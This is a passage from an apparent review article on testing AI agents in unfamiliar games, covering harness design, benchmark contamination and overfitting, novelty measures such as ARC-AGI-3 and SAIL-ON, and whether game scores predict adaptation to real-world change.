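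This does not quite follow, because Python code can find every red cell on a board or list what changed between two frames, so the Duke harness may have helped with perception as well as memory. Later entrants to the foundation's competition also found that how the board was presented to the model mattered. The Duck, a harness from the research company Tufa Labs that won the first milestone prize in June, offers a small open model the board as an image, as a grid of text and through a tool that isolates regions, and the model chooses among them. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs attributed its gains to images and better base models. There is also direct evidence of misreading, since Aioanei and colleagues found that the model had copied a single cell wrongly in the play that got stuck.

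### Writing the rules down as a program

Memory settings preserve what a model has already thought. A harness can also organise how it thinks. Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built and tested on DiG-bench, makes the model treat its idea of the rules as a program and hold that program to account:

1. The model writes the rules it believes in as code that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state.
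2. The harness runs the code on every move so far and checks whether it reproduces what happened. If it does not, the model has to revise it.
3. The model plans inside the program, trying sequences of moves there until one wins.
4. The harness plays the plan in the real game, compares each result with the prediction, and stops at the first mismatch. The mismatch becomes new evidence, and the model revises the program again.

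In the cottage with the reversed chest, a model might begin with the ordinary rule that a player with the key can open the chest. If it has tried that once and failed, the check against history rejects the program without using a move. The model might then write that the chest opens for a player who is not carrying the key. Under this rule, the shortest plan is to drop the key and open the chest. If the chest stays shut, the agent stops and has one surprising result to explain, rather than making ten more moves based on a false idea.

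Each step addresses a weakness found in other experiments. The stuck model that Aioanei and colleagues studied often kept using a rule after seeing evidence against it, and an automatic check against the record prevents this. When Świechowski and colleagues asked models to simulate games in their heads, small errors accumulated over a few moves. Code applies even a wrong rule consistently, so its errors are easier to trace. But every rule that fits the record passes the check, and several may fit, as in the letter puzzle, where eight observations agreed with a wrong rule. In the cottage, "the player must not be carrying the key" and "the player must be carrying nothing" both fit a single failed attempt with the key. A program that passes can therefore still be wrong if the experiments didn't rule out the alternatives.

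The harness Schema raised GPT-6 Astra's wins on the hardest public games of DiG-bench from 5 to 17 in 27 attempts. The difference is large, but there are only three such games, and Zeng and colleagues were testing their own harness. The other public games left less room for improvement, because Astra at its maximum setting already won most of the public games without Schema.

Battleday and colleagues found in August that agentic harnesses did not help. The two results are compatible because they did not yet have access to Astra, and a method that depends on writing an accurate simulator helps only a model that can write one. In Dainese and colleagues' experiment with a simplified RTFM, planning with an inaccurate program was sometimes no better than random play. DiG-bench also leaves less for a harness to improve. Its boards usually fit on one line, so a model does not lose its early moves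 after 40 turns. Extra steps within the limit do not lower the DiG-bench score, whereas ARC-AGI-3 rewards every action that planning saves.

Extra machinery around the model also failed to help some entries in the foundation's competition. Tufa Labs found that The Duck's model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised with code. The third-place entry had one component that proposed several actions and another that chose between them, but both were switched off in its best run.

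The strongest entries still put a lot of engineering around their models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card and no internet access. The agent tests each idea with a few actions at a time and keeps confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which survive when the conversation becomes too long. The model's weights stay fixed during the test games, but one of the two final submissions loaded weights trained by RL on recordings of the agent's earlier work. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, and Alexis Fox, one of the designers of the Duke harness, and colleagues won first place for the best paper, which describes a method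 that lets a model search its complete history with code.

### What should count as the system under test?

The foundation argues for a common plain setup because it defines general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that nobody specially prepared the system for. A harness can contain any amount of its designers' intelligence. To show this, the foundation released one that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves. Less extreme harnesses can include hints about the genre, such as a rule for which shapes are worth clicking, and a higher score then reflects the designer more than the model. The foundation compares its own procedure to testing a person who arrives with no briefing and no tools.

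The foundation's evidence is weaker than its argument. It cites TR87 and BP35 to show that success with a harness on known games does not carry over to unknown ones, but two games are too few to settle whether harnesses generalise. The designers of the Duke harness had seen neither game, yet it scored 97.1% on TR87, so it carried over very well there. Its 0.0% on BP35 may reflect the game's difficulty, since 12 of the 14 people who tried BP35 failed to beat it.

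The comparison with the person in the testing centre also favours the other side in one respect, because that person remembers why they pressed the last key. ARC Prize points out that people and models received identical information. This is true of the instructions, but the standard harness discarded a model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI argues that no benchmark measures a model on its own, because someone always chooses the settings, and that a fair test uses the settings people actually use. It trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained. Removing that reasoning tests whether a model happens to write good notes in its visible reply, which is a useful skill but a different one from learning the rules of a game.

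Chollet largely accepted this for memory. In his reply, reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. Using different settings for different providers makes comparisons less even, but Chollet considers this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." The two columns for GPT-6 Astra, published five weeks later, follow this approach.

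Tools such as a Python interpreter are a harder case, because the people who set the human baseline in the testing centre had none. A person who could write a simulator between moves would probably need fewer actions too, so when a model with tools scores above 100% of human efficiency, the score partly reflects the tools. This doesn't matter to a reader who wants to know whether a product can cope with an unfamiliar task, because the product will have its tools. The provider adapter is the fairest setup available for testing whether a model learns as efficiently as a person, because it restores the memory that a person has and contains no strategy for these games.

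The boundary between model and setup also changes over time. The foundation cites step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3 and later became part of o1. It expects the most general ideas from harness research to go the same way. If a future model writes and checks a program of the rules without being asked, the gain now credited to Schema will appear in the standard column.

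## Are the test games really new to the agent?

Most of the scores in the previous sections are evidence of adaptation only if the game was new to the agent. But an agent can know a good deal about a game it has never played. In the cottage example, it may have read a walkthrough of that cottage, practised in thousands of similar ones, or learned from reading about adventure games that keys open chests and dark cellars require a lamp. A precaution against one kind of familiarity often doesn't prevent the others.

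### Remembered walkthroughs

Researchers have mostly looked for remembered solutions in Zork, because players have written so much about it. In 2023, ChatGPT knew what the game was but not how to win it. When Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, asked it for a walkthrough, it invented one in which the mailbox by the house contains a brass lantern. They then gave it the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough and asked where particular moves would lead. It answered correctly for about 75% of single moves in the walkthrough but only 29% when they reversed the same routes, so it had learned little from the walkthrough beyond the moves themselves.

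Models still played Zork I badly at the start of 2026. Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and two Claude models up to 500 moves per run. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of 350 points, and detailed instructions from the game's manual made no difference. Claude wrote that "The maze in Zork I has a specific solution", then began exploring it by trial and error. Gerrits could not rule out contamination but took the low scores as a sign that there was little or none.

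Low scores are weak evidence that a game is new to an agent, because a model can have learned a solution and still fail to carry it out. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of graphical adventure games, includes a quiz on situations from the games. GPT-4o's answers showed contamination or were made up on 3 of 10 questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of having seen the games but played better. In one case, GPT-4o had information specific to the game but did not take the corresponding action when it played.

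Stronger models are better at using what they remember. On the first step of Zork I, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues think that earlier models also began remembered sequences but fell into loops after the first death or surprise, whereas Astra returns to the sequence and finishes it. This may help explain why Claude Opus 5.5 earned every point in Zork I within a year of Opus 4.5 scoring 75, though the comparison is rough because Gerrits ended a run when the player died. Walkthroughs were available to both models' developers, so contamination doesn't raise every score by the same amount.

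Even Astra's recall is patchy. In 21 of the Jericho games, a walkthrough earns every point within 500 commands, but Astra did not do so in any of its five attempts. It averaged 86% of the points in Zork I and 10% in Sorcerer, another Infocom game. Nobody has worked out how much of its Jericho score comes from memory and how much from solving puzzles as it goes.

Comparing models also leaves it unclear whether they rely on memory of a game. For *lmgame-Bench* (2025), researchers asked models to reproduce the evidence lists and cross-examinations from the first two cases of the courtroom game Ace Attorney. Models whose text came closer to the real script also tended to play better. Memory may have helped them, but stronger models would probably both remember more and reason better.

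### Practice on look-alikes

An agent can also be well prepared for a secret game if it has practised on enough similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation raised this problem about its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which use puzzles rather than games. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule and the official test puzzles are secret, so a model cannot simply memorise the answers.

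Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that models have overfitted to these benchmarks anyway, because the secret puzzles are too similar to the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way for a developer to exploit this:

1. A model writes new puzzles in the same format.
2. It solves them, and a program checks the solutions.
3. The model trains on the reasoning behind the correct solutions, and the cycle starts again.

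A practice set of millions of puzzles covers the format so densely that almost any test puzzle closely resembles one in the set, so the model has little left to work out during the test.

The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received ARC puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or the colours that the digits stand for. Gemini's reasoning nevertheless included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both colours match the ARC code, and a model could hardly have guessed them from the digits.

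The example is good evidence that Gemini's training data included material about ARC. It is weaker evidence that Gemini practised densely on generated puzzles, because a model could have learned the colour code from public descriptions of the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues cannot tell whether the overfitting was deliberate, or how much it raised scores. Generated puzzles do seem to help, though. The team that won the foundation's 2025 competition made heavy use of them, along with extra training during the test, and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model.

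*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways of overfitting to a benchmark of games. In *task-specific* overfitting, developers train an agent on the public games they then score it on, or build a harness around those games. In *domain-specific* overfitting, they prepare it for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for instance by training it on synthetic look-alikes or giving its harness strategies that suit the format. Task-specific overfitting fails on hidden games, but domain-specific overfitting can succeed because the hidden games have the same 64 × 64 grid, handful of actions and progression of levels as the public ones.

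The foundation therefore keeps specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. It can enforce this for harnesses, but it cannot inspect what a company trained its model on. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 0.5% to 100% in nine months could reflect general progress, practice on similar games or both. Results on other formats suggest general progress explains a good part of the rise. Claude Opus 5, for example, also won most of the games in DiG-bench, which has no coloured grids.

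### Knowing how such games usually work

An agent that has never seen a game or anything built like it may still know the conventions of the genre. *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Rably, Inat Aphone* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) introduces a text environment called AdventureGame to test how much this knowledge helps. The basic task is to deliver three household objects to the right places within 50 turns. In the harder version, the objects start inside closed containers and farther from their destinations.

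Further versions replace ordinary words with invented ones:

- With *a few* invented words, three nouns and one verb change, and the prompt explains the verb. To put the book on the shelf, the agent has to type "aphon decte on stord".
- With *more* invented words, nine nouns and three verbs change. The prompt lists the new verbs without explaining them, so the agent has to try them out.
- With *all* content words invented, the agent has to change the states of unknown objects with unknown verbs. The command "mator subst", for example, makes the subst "dent". Some objects need two actions in the right order.

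The table shows how many of 16 games each model finished with every goal achieved.

| Model | Ordinary words, easy | Ordinary words, hard | A few invented | More invented | All invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 13 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 12 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

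Claude did at least as well without familiar words as with them, while DeepSeek-V3 lost every game once all the words were new. Jordan and colleagues conclude that strong common-sense knowledge hindered learning in every model except Claude. The scores don't fully support this, because the versions differ in other ways too. The version with more invented words also leaves out the explanation that the version with a few includes. The version with only invented words is simpler, with four rooms in a row and no hidden objects. As Jordan and colleagues also say, this is probably why o3-mini recovered in it.

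A model may also learn a new word without being able to use it. In one game, o3-mini tried the unknown verbs and got enough feedback to learn that "aling" means take and "vater" means open, but it then failed to use them properly and ran out of turns after meeting one of its three goals. One person with a background in computational linguistics played five games of each type and finished them all. One player is too few to show how people in general would do, and all the models in the table now have much stronger successors.

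### What the usual precautions achieve

Keeping test games private is the standard defence against recall. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has far more private games than public ones. Secrecy is never complete, because testing a commercial model means sending the game to the company that runs it, so the foundation keeps its competition games separate and gives them to only a few partners. Secrecy also does little to prevent practice on similar tasks, as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 show. Outsiders also have to rely on the designers' claims about how novel the private games are.

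The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, so an agent trained on variations of the public games will mostly have practised the wrong things. This makes overfitting harder, but the shared format still gives a prepared agent some advantage. The hidden games are also more difficult, so if an agent does worse on them, nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to novelty.

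Invented words prevent a model from relying on what it knows about books and shelves, but they do not necessarily change the rules. If the chest in the cottage is called a "decte", the key still opens it, and an agent that tries the key on everything will win. Only the last version of AdventureGame, with its arbitrary state changes, comes close to testing new rules.

Rules that contradict common sense work better here, since an agent that relies on convention will make the wrong move. Learn2Play Bench, for example, rewards stealing a colleague's lunch, and swapping the knights and bishops in chess tested GPT-4 in a similar way. This method could stop working if designers keep reversing the obvious rule, because models could learn to try the opposite.

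*Procedural generation* supplies as many new games as researchers want, so memorising the solution to any one game is of little use. But the games recombine the generator's parts, and anyone who has the generator can train an agent on it. DeepMind did this openly with its agent AdA, which trained on billions of tasks from the generator that also produced its test tasks. Cui and colleagues suggest having one model write games for another to play, with a person in between. The person matters because the model writing the games has probably learned from much the same text as the model playing them.

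A model's training cut-off date can show that it has not read about a particular game, as with GPT-6 Astra and the public games of DiG-bench. This check has to be repeated for each new model, and it will eventually fail. Cui and colleagues write that contamination puts every human-written game "on a timer", because a game enters the training data once people publish transcripts of it. Their release of 47,022 game records may speed this up. For commercially licensed games they publish only the agents' actions, seeds and scores, but the winning actions still amount to a walkthrough.

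Readers can also learn little from a cut-off date about games that a company built for later training, or about what the product remembers from earlier chats. The chatbots in Gerrits's experiment could see their previous conversations, so by the fifth run Zork was not strictly new to them. Gerrits saw no sign that they learned from those conversations, but a better model might.

### When are two games too alike?

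The foundation also tries to measure novelty directly. For a pair of games $A$ and $B$, it considers a program $p_A$ that solves the first, a program $p_B$ that solves the second, and a single program $p_{AB}$ that solves both. If $|p|$ is the length of a program, the games are probably too alike when

$$|p_{AB}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|p_A| + |p_B|\big)$$

The idea is that games with the same underlying logic should share most of their solution. Suppose the cottage game with the locked chest and the game with the dark cellar can each be won by a 100-line program. If the two programs share 80 lines, because both have to find an object and carry it to the cellar, a single program that wins both games needs 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 lines. That is over the limit of 100, so the games count as distinct even though they share four-fifths of their solutions.

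The test is more lenient than it looks. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so if $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shortest possible solutions, the joint program must be at least as long as the longer of the two. It is therefore at least as long as their average, which is the right-hand side of the formula. The games can then fail the test only if $p_A$ and $p_B$ have the same length and one program of that length solves both games. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so some other pairs will fail in practice, but the test still mainly catches near-duplicates.

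The formula also measures the wrong kind of similarity for some purposes. A solution program contains the winning procedure, but the player's main difficulty is finding that procedure. Two games might need completely different programs and still reward the same way of exploring, such as pressing every key once and watching what changes. An agent that has practised this routine on similar games has an advantage in both. The formula does not account for what the agent has already met in training, which determines whether a game is new or familiar to it.

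### Familiarity as a skill

People also bring experience to a new game. Someone who has finished ten adventure games will open every container, read every note and keep the lamp, and few would call that cheating. The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 came from members of the public, many of whom had presumably played video games and so would have expected an easy first level and later levels that build on it. A benchmark that penalised all such knowledge would hold agents to a standard that no human player meets.

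This is a good reply when the agent's advantage is knowledge of the genre. It doesn't excuse recall, because a person who has memorised the walkthrough isn't adapting either. Practice on look-alike games is harder to judge, and the amount matters. A keen player may learn a few hundred games in a lifetime, while a developer could generate millions for an agent to practise on. That practice is good preparation if the aim is to build an agent that plays games of this type. It becomes a problem when somebody uses the score as evidence that the agent learns unfamiliar rules quickly, which is how the foundation wants to use it.

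Privately written games help show what models can do when recall is unlikely. *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (derekjames, June 2026) reported that language models were still failing to escape from a handmade dungeon with a rotating room. Claude Opus 5 escaped later that summer in 76 turns, compared with 48 for perfect play. derekjames then checked that no hints had leaked between the parts of the harness.

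The author had already published a description of the dungeon's central puzzle in April and again in June, so a model with recent enough training data could have read it. This is unlikely to have helped Opus 5, which first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, then that it opened a lock. It discovered the rotating room only when it noticed a newly open passage on the way back from checking the lock. A model that remembered the answer would have had no reason to test either idea.

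Knowledge of the genre must still have helped, since keys, cranks and riddles are standard in adventure games. However, one puzzle goes against the convention, found in Zork, that a player without a light is in danger. In this dungeon the player has to put out the torch to find the brass key, because the glowing moss that marks its container is visible only in the dark. Opus 5 solved that puzzle too, with some help from the dungeon's riddles.

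## Does success in new games show readiness for open-ended novelty?

An agent may win a game that is entirely new to it and still be badly prepared for surprises elsewhere. Hospitals, businesses and laboratories present problems that nobody designed and whose rules are unwritten. How well a game score predicts an agent's performance on such problems depends on what they have in common with games.

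### The case for games

The best-known argument comes from François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which holds that skill at a single task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough practice or built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to play draughts. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. Suppose two agents with the same starting knowledge both learn to win the cottage game every time, one after two attempts and the other after ten thousand. They are equally skilled at the game, but by this definition the first is more intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, uses the same idea to define artificial general intelligence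 as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Games suit this definition because researchers can invent one that nobody has practised, limit the knowledge it requires and count every action. But the definition is about efficiency over some range of tasks, so a result on coloured grids doesn't extend to other tasks unless somebody can show that the grids represent a wider range.

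Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, argue that success in new games can show readiness for open-ended novelty. They want to sample tests from the "Multiverse of Human Games", all the games that people have made or could make for one another to enjoy. They reason that people design games partly to prepare for real challenges, so the whole collection covers nearly every human skill. On this view, an agent that could learn any of these games as well as a person, with the same amount of play, would have the abilities that people need in the world.

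The researchers first built 100 games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam. A language model wrote a simplified version of each, and a person played it and asked for corrections, which took about half an hour per game. They then had 106 people play ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played for the same amount of game time, with pauses to compute their moves. On a scale where the median person scores 100, the best model scored 8.5.

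That figure is a geometric mean, which a few very low scores can pull down sharply. A model that scored 100, matching the median person, in half the games and 1, the minimum, in the other half would average $\sqrt{100 \times 1} = 10$. The models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games, and in most of the others they reached 10–30% of the human level. Much stronger models have since replaced them all.

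The experiment is easier to defend than the inference from games to real life. To get a usable test, Ying and colleagues kept only games that a person could play within minutes, that had a numerical score and that needed little specialised knowledge. They acknowledge that their first 100 are mostly casual digital games. Adding more games would widen the sample, but any game that meets these criteria leaves out some of what makes real problems difficult.

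### What the designer settles in advance

The specification for these 100 games shows how much a designer decides before play begins. Players choose each move from a short list of keys, and their score rises as they progress. They get enough lives to learn from their mistakes and can reset a game they can no longer win. Most of the benchmarks in earlier sections have similar features, but many real tasks lack at least one of them.

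| What a game usually provides | What the player need not do | A real task without it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of actions | Think of what could be done | A traveller whose train is cancelled could rebook, hire a car, join the meeting by video or stay at home |
| A win condition | Decide what counts as success | A town council has to find a use for an empty factory |
| Consistent rules | Check whether old knowledge still holds | A programmer's script stops working after a software update |
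| A solution | Decide when to give up | A mathematician tries to prove a conjecture that may be false |
| Cheap retries | Weigh the cost of a mistake | A surgeon cannot start an operation again |

Some benchmarks remove part of this help. ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench, for example, hide the win condition, but the player still knows that there is one, and knowing that a solution exists helps. A player who finds a lamp in the cottage can guess that it has a purpose because the designer put it there, while a scientist who gets an odd reading has no assurance that it means anything.

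Looking at something is also usually harmless in games. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested agents in small worlds where it is not. The agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but it cannot change anything it has read about. Reading the wrong record therefore locks the fact it needs to change. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna played perfectly without the lock. With it, they read the wrong record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes and won less often. A one-sentence reminder on every record prevented most of these mistakes, so the models could work out the consequence but did not reliably do so without the reminder. Medical researchers face a real version of this trap, because they can no longer run a blind trial once they look up which patients received the drug.

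### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define "open-ended" more exactly. A system is open-ended to a given observer if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. Things are novel if they surprise an observer who has seen the earlier ones, and learnable if seeing more of the history makes them easier to predict. A clock is learnable but soon stops being novel. Television static always differs from what came before, but watching more of it doesn't make it easier to predict.

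Whether a system's behaviour is surprising, and whether people can learn from it, depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go. An average player finds its moves surprising earlier in its training than an expert does, and eventually cannot learn from them because the style is too strange.

A finite set of games cannot meet this definition. Each of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 may surprise an agent and teach it something, but the agent eventually runs out of new games, and replaying old ones doesn't help because they are deterministic. A program that generates unlimited games from a fixed set of parts has a similar limit, since an observer who has learned the parts and how they combine will find later games no more surprising than earlier ones. AI GameStore comes closer, because people keep inventing games and Ying and colleagues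 plan to keep adding them. ARC Prize acknowledges that its own benchmark is limited, describing its games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals".

A finite set of games could still be a useful test, since an agent in the real world also meets a finite number of surprises and the games could be a fair sample of them. But nobody knows how to draw such a sample. The games in a benchmark share a designer's choices about actions, goals and solvability, so adding more of them doesn't show how an agent copes without those choices.

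### Rules that change without warning

Consistent rules are the feature that researchers have removed most systematically. In February 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019) quotes the programme's manager, Ted Senator, who asked how an AI system would cope if the rules of chess changed in the middle of a game, so that rooks could move like bishops. Senator said the system would have to recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt its response and update its model of the world. SAIL-ON began that November, and its organisers planned to run it until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020).

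One of its test environments was the board game Monopoly. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe the simulator, which they first demonstrated in 2020. It can change the game in several ways:

- An *attribute* novelty changes a property of something familiar. If Boardwalk, the most expensive property, becomes the only lime-green one, a player can build houses on it without first buying its partner, Park Place.
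- A *class* novelty adds a new kind of thing, such as another type of building.
- A *representation* novelty changes the layout, for instance by extending a tax square over five spaces.

Each test is a tournament, a series of games. The agent plays the first few under normal rules, and then the evaluators introduce a change that lasts until the end. The agent's developers don't know what the change will be or when it will come, and the agent may not stop to retrain. It signals when it is confident that something has changed. The evaluators record its win rate before and after the change, and again towards the end in case it needs several games to adjust.

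Noticing a change and recovering from it get separate scores, and an agent can do well on one but badly on the other. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) tested their agent against three simple programmed opponents in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. A detection counts only if the agent raised no false alarm before the change.

| Change | Detected (%) | Games won (%) | Best rival team: detected (%) | Best rival team: games won (%) |
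|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.5 | | 63.6 |
| Attribute, medium difficulty | 90 | 94.4 | 90 | 68.5 |
| Representation, hard | 32 | 81.6 | 20 | 67.7 |
| Class, hard | 48 | 28.9 | 24 | 43.2 |

The agent missed two thirds of the hard changes to the layout and still won more often than under the normal rules, which fits how it chose moves. It estimated the value of the position after each possible move from its current assets, the rents it expected and its chances of completing a colour set, using the rents and positions currently on the board. A new layout therefore changed its choices whether or not the agent detected the change. By contrast, it detected hard class novelties twice as often as its rival but won far fewer games, presumably because its formula did not cover new kinds of object.

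The Monopoly agent in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* detected 73.8% of the changes to the game with no false alarms. Its win rate didn't always fall when it missed a change, so some of the missed changes may not have required a new strategy. The detection score may therefore partly measure whether the agent notices changes that don't affect its chances of winning.

NovGrid, the grid world in which keys swap roles, measures recovery in more detail. Balloch and colleagues record how well the old policy does immediately after the change compared with random play, how well the agent does after one more episode, how many steps it takes to settle and what level it reaches. They trained an ordinary RL agent for 500,000 steps and then swapped the keys. Its score fell to 0.05, against zero for random play, and was 0.22 after one episode. It took about 300,000 more steps to settle at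 0.8, below its earlier level. The agent needed more than half its original training time to learn that a different key opens the door, and recovery that slow would hardly be useful outside a simulation.

### The same test for language models

Language models can change their behaviour within a conversation without retraining, so this kind of slow recovery is less of a problem for them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether they notice a change and act on it.

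The most realistic test doesn't use a game. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that complete tasks by typing commands to a computer. Their method has a model solve a task, lists the assumptions behind the solution, and breaks one of them. For example, if the solution saved its result in a certain folder, the new version might make that folder read-only. The instructions stay the same, so they don't mention the change. Singh and colleagues kept a version only if the old solution failed and at least one new attempt succeeded. The table gives success rates on 140 pairs of tasks.

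| Model | Original task (%) | Changed task (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 |

The average drop across seven models was 31 points here, and 26 and 16 points on two other sets of tasks. GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 did about equally well on the original tasks but differed by 13 points on the changed ones, so success on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted to the changes. GPT-5.5's result may overstate its ability to adapt, because Singh and colleagues used that model to build the changes and to confirm that each changed task was solvable.

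Telling the models about the change recovered 72% of the loss on average. The models therefore struggled mostly to work out what had changed, although they often saw the evidence. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 79% and revised its strategy in 78%, compared with 55% and 47% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often repeated what had already failed.

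Reinforcement learning on original tasks raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 36% to 57% on original tasks but only from 7% to 11% on changed ones. When half the training tasks were changed versions, success on changed tasks reached 28–30%, with no loss on original tasks.

AdaExploreBench, the set of decision tasks with an unannounced rule change, scores whether agents recognise the change separately from how well they decide. Wang and colleagues ask the agent before and after the change which facts matter and in which direction, and check whether its answers differ in the right way. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 64% of what had changed, GPT-6 Sol 48% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 45%, and the three ranked in the same order on their decisions. DeepSeek ran the most experiments and most often repeated old ones after the change, but it still came last of the three.

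Noticing a rule change seems to be necessary but not sufficient for adapting to it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent with a component that raises an alarm when new observations contradict what it has learned. Every time the agent adapted to a new rule, the alarm had come first. In four cases, it raised the alarm but then misidentified the new rule or ran out of steps. This is one system built around its alarm, so the pattern might not hold for others. The Monopoly agent often did well without noticing any change.

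Language models have had mixed results on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a classic psychological test in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that language models were much less accurate than people and did not improve with more turns under a rule, even though the instructions warned them that the rule would change. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for models that process images. Both studies are more than a year old. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) separates two mistakes that the total score does not distinguish: returning to a rule that feedback has already ruled out, and drifting away from a rule after learning it.

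In some of these tests the agent knows a change is coming. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) lets an agent explore a small environment, then alters one rule and asks it to press a button when it spots the difference. This tests whether the agent learned the original rules well. An agent doing real work would also have to suspect a change without being told to look for one.

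### Does playing games improve anything else?

If games exercise general abilities, training on them should help with other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having each one play both sides of three small games: noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a negotiation game. They rewarded only the final result. On eight sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and that of the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 39.5% to 49.6%.

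The smaller model reached 43.4% after training on poker alone, so the other two games added little. It reached 39.7% after training to imitate 25,000 expert games. Both Qwen models are *base* models, which have had little training in answering questions, so part of the gain may come from learning to write out their reasoning at all. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had such training, gained only 2.0 points.

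Later studies found similar results. After pretraining, the model in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) was trained on logic puzzles and no mathematics. The share of hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%, though this doesn't measure how reliably it solves them. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a model on 100 games, and it scored 63.5% on a collection of generated reasoning problems, higher than versions trained on mathematics or code.

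No failed replication of SPIRAL seems to have been published, but researchers often leave negative results unpublished. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that SPIRAL's method of rewarding only wins can teach rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen" as readily as useful habits such as listing the cases. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers still debate how far the effects of RL carry over to other subjects.

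These gains are evidence that games can build abilities useful elsewhere. They are weaker evidence that a game *score* predicts how an agent will handle novelty. The later tests consist of fixed questions with known answers, so they share most of the features in the table above. None of these studies tests prediction, which would require giving many models both unfamiliar games and real tasks whose conditions have changed, and checking whether the same models do well on both.

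### A proof in mathematics and 7.8% on puzzles

A model can prove an old mathematical conjecture and still do poorly at new games, as an episode in July 2026 showed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, one can choose a collection of loops that passes along every link exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games ordinary people can learn in minutes.

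Much of the gap came from the harness, since OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games by restoring its memory. Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, so part of the gap came from a weakness in the model. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, largely overcame that weakness two months later, scoring close to 100%.

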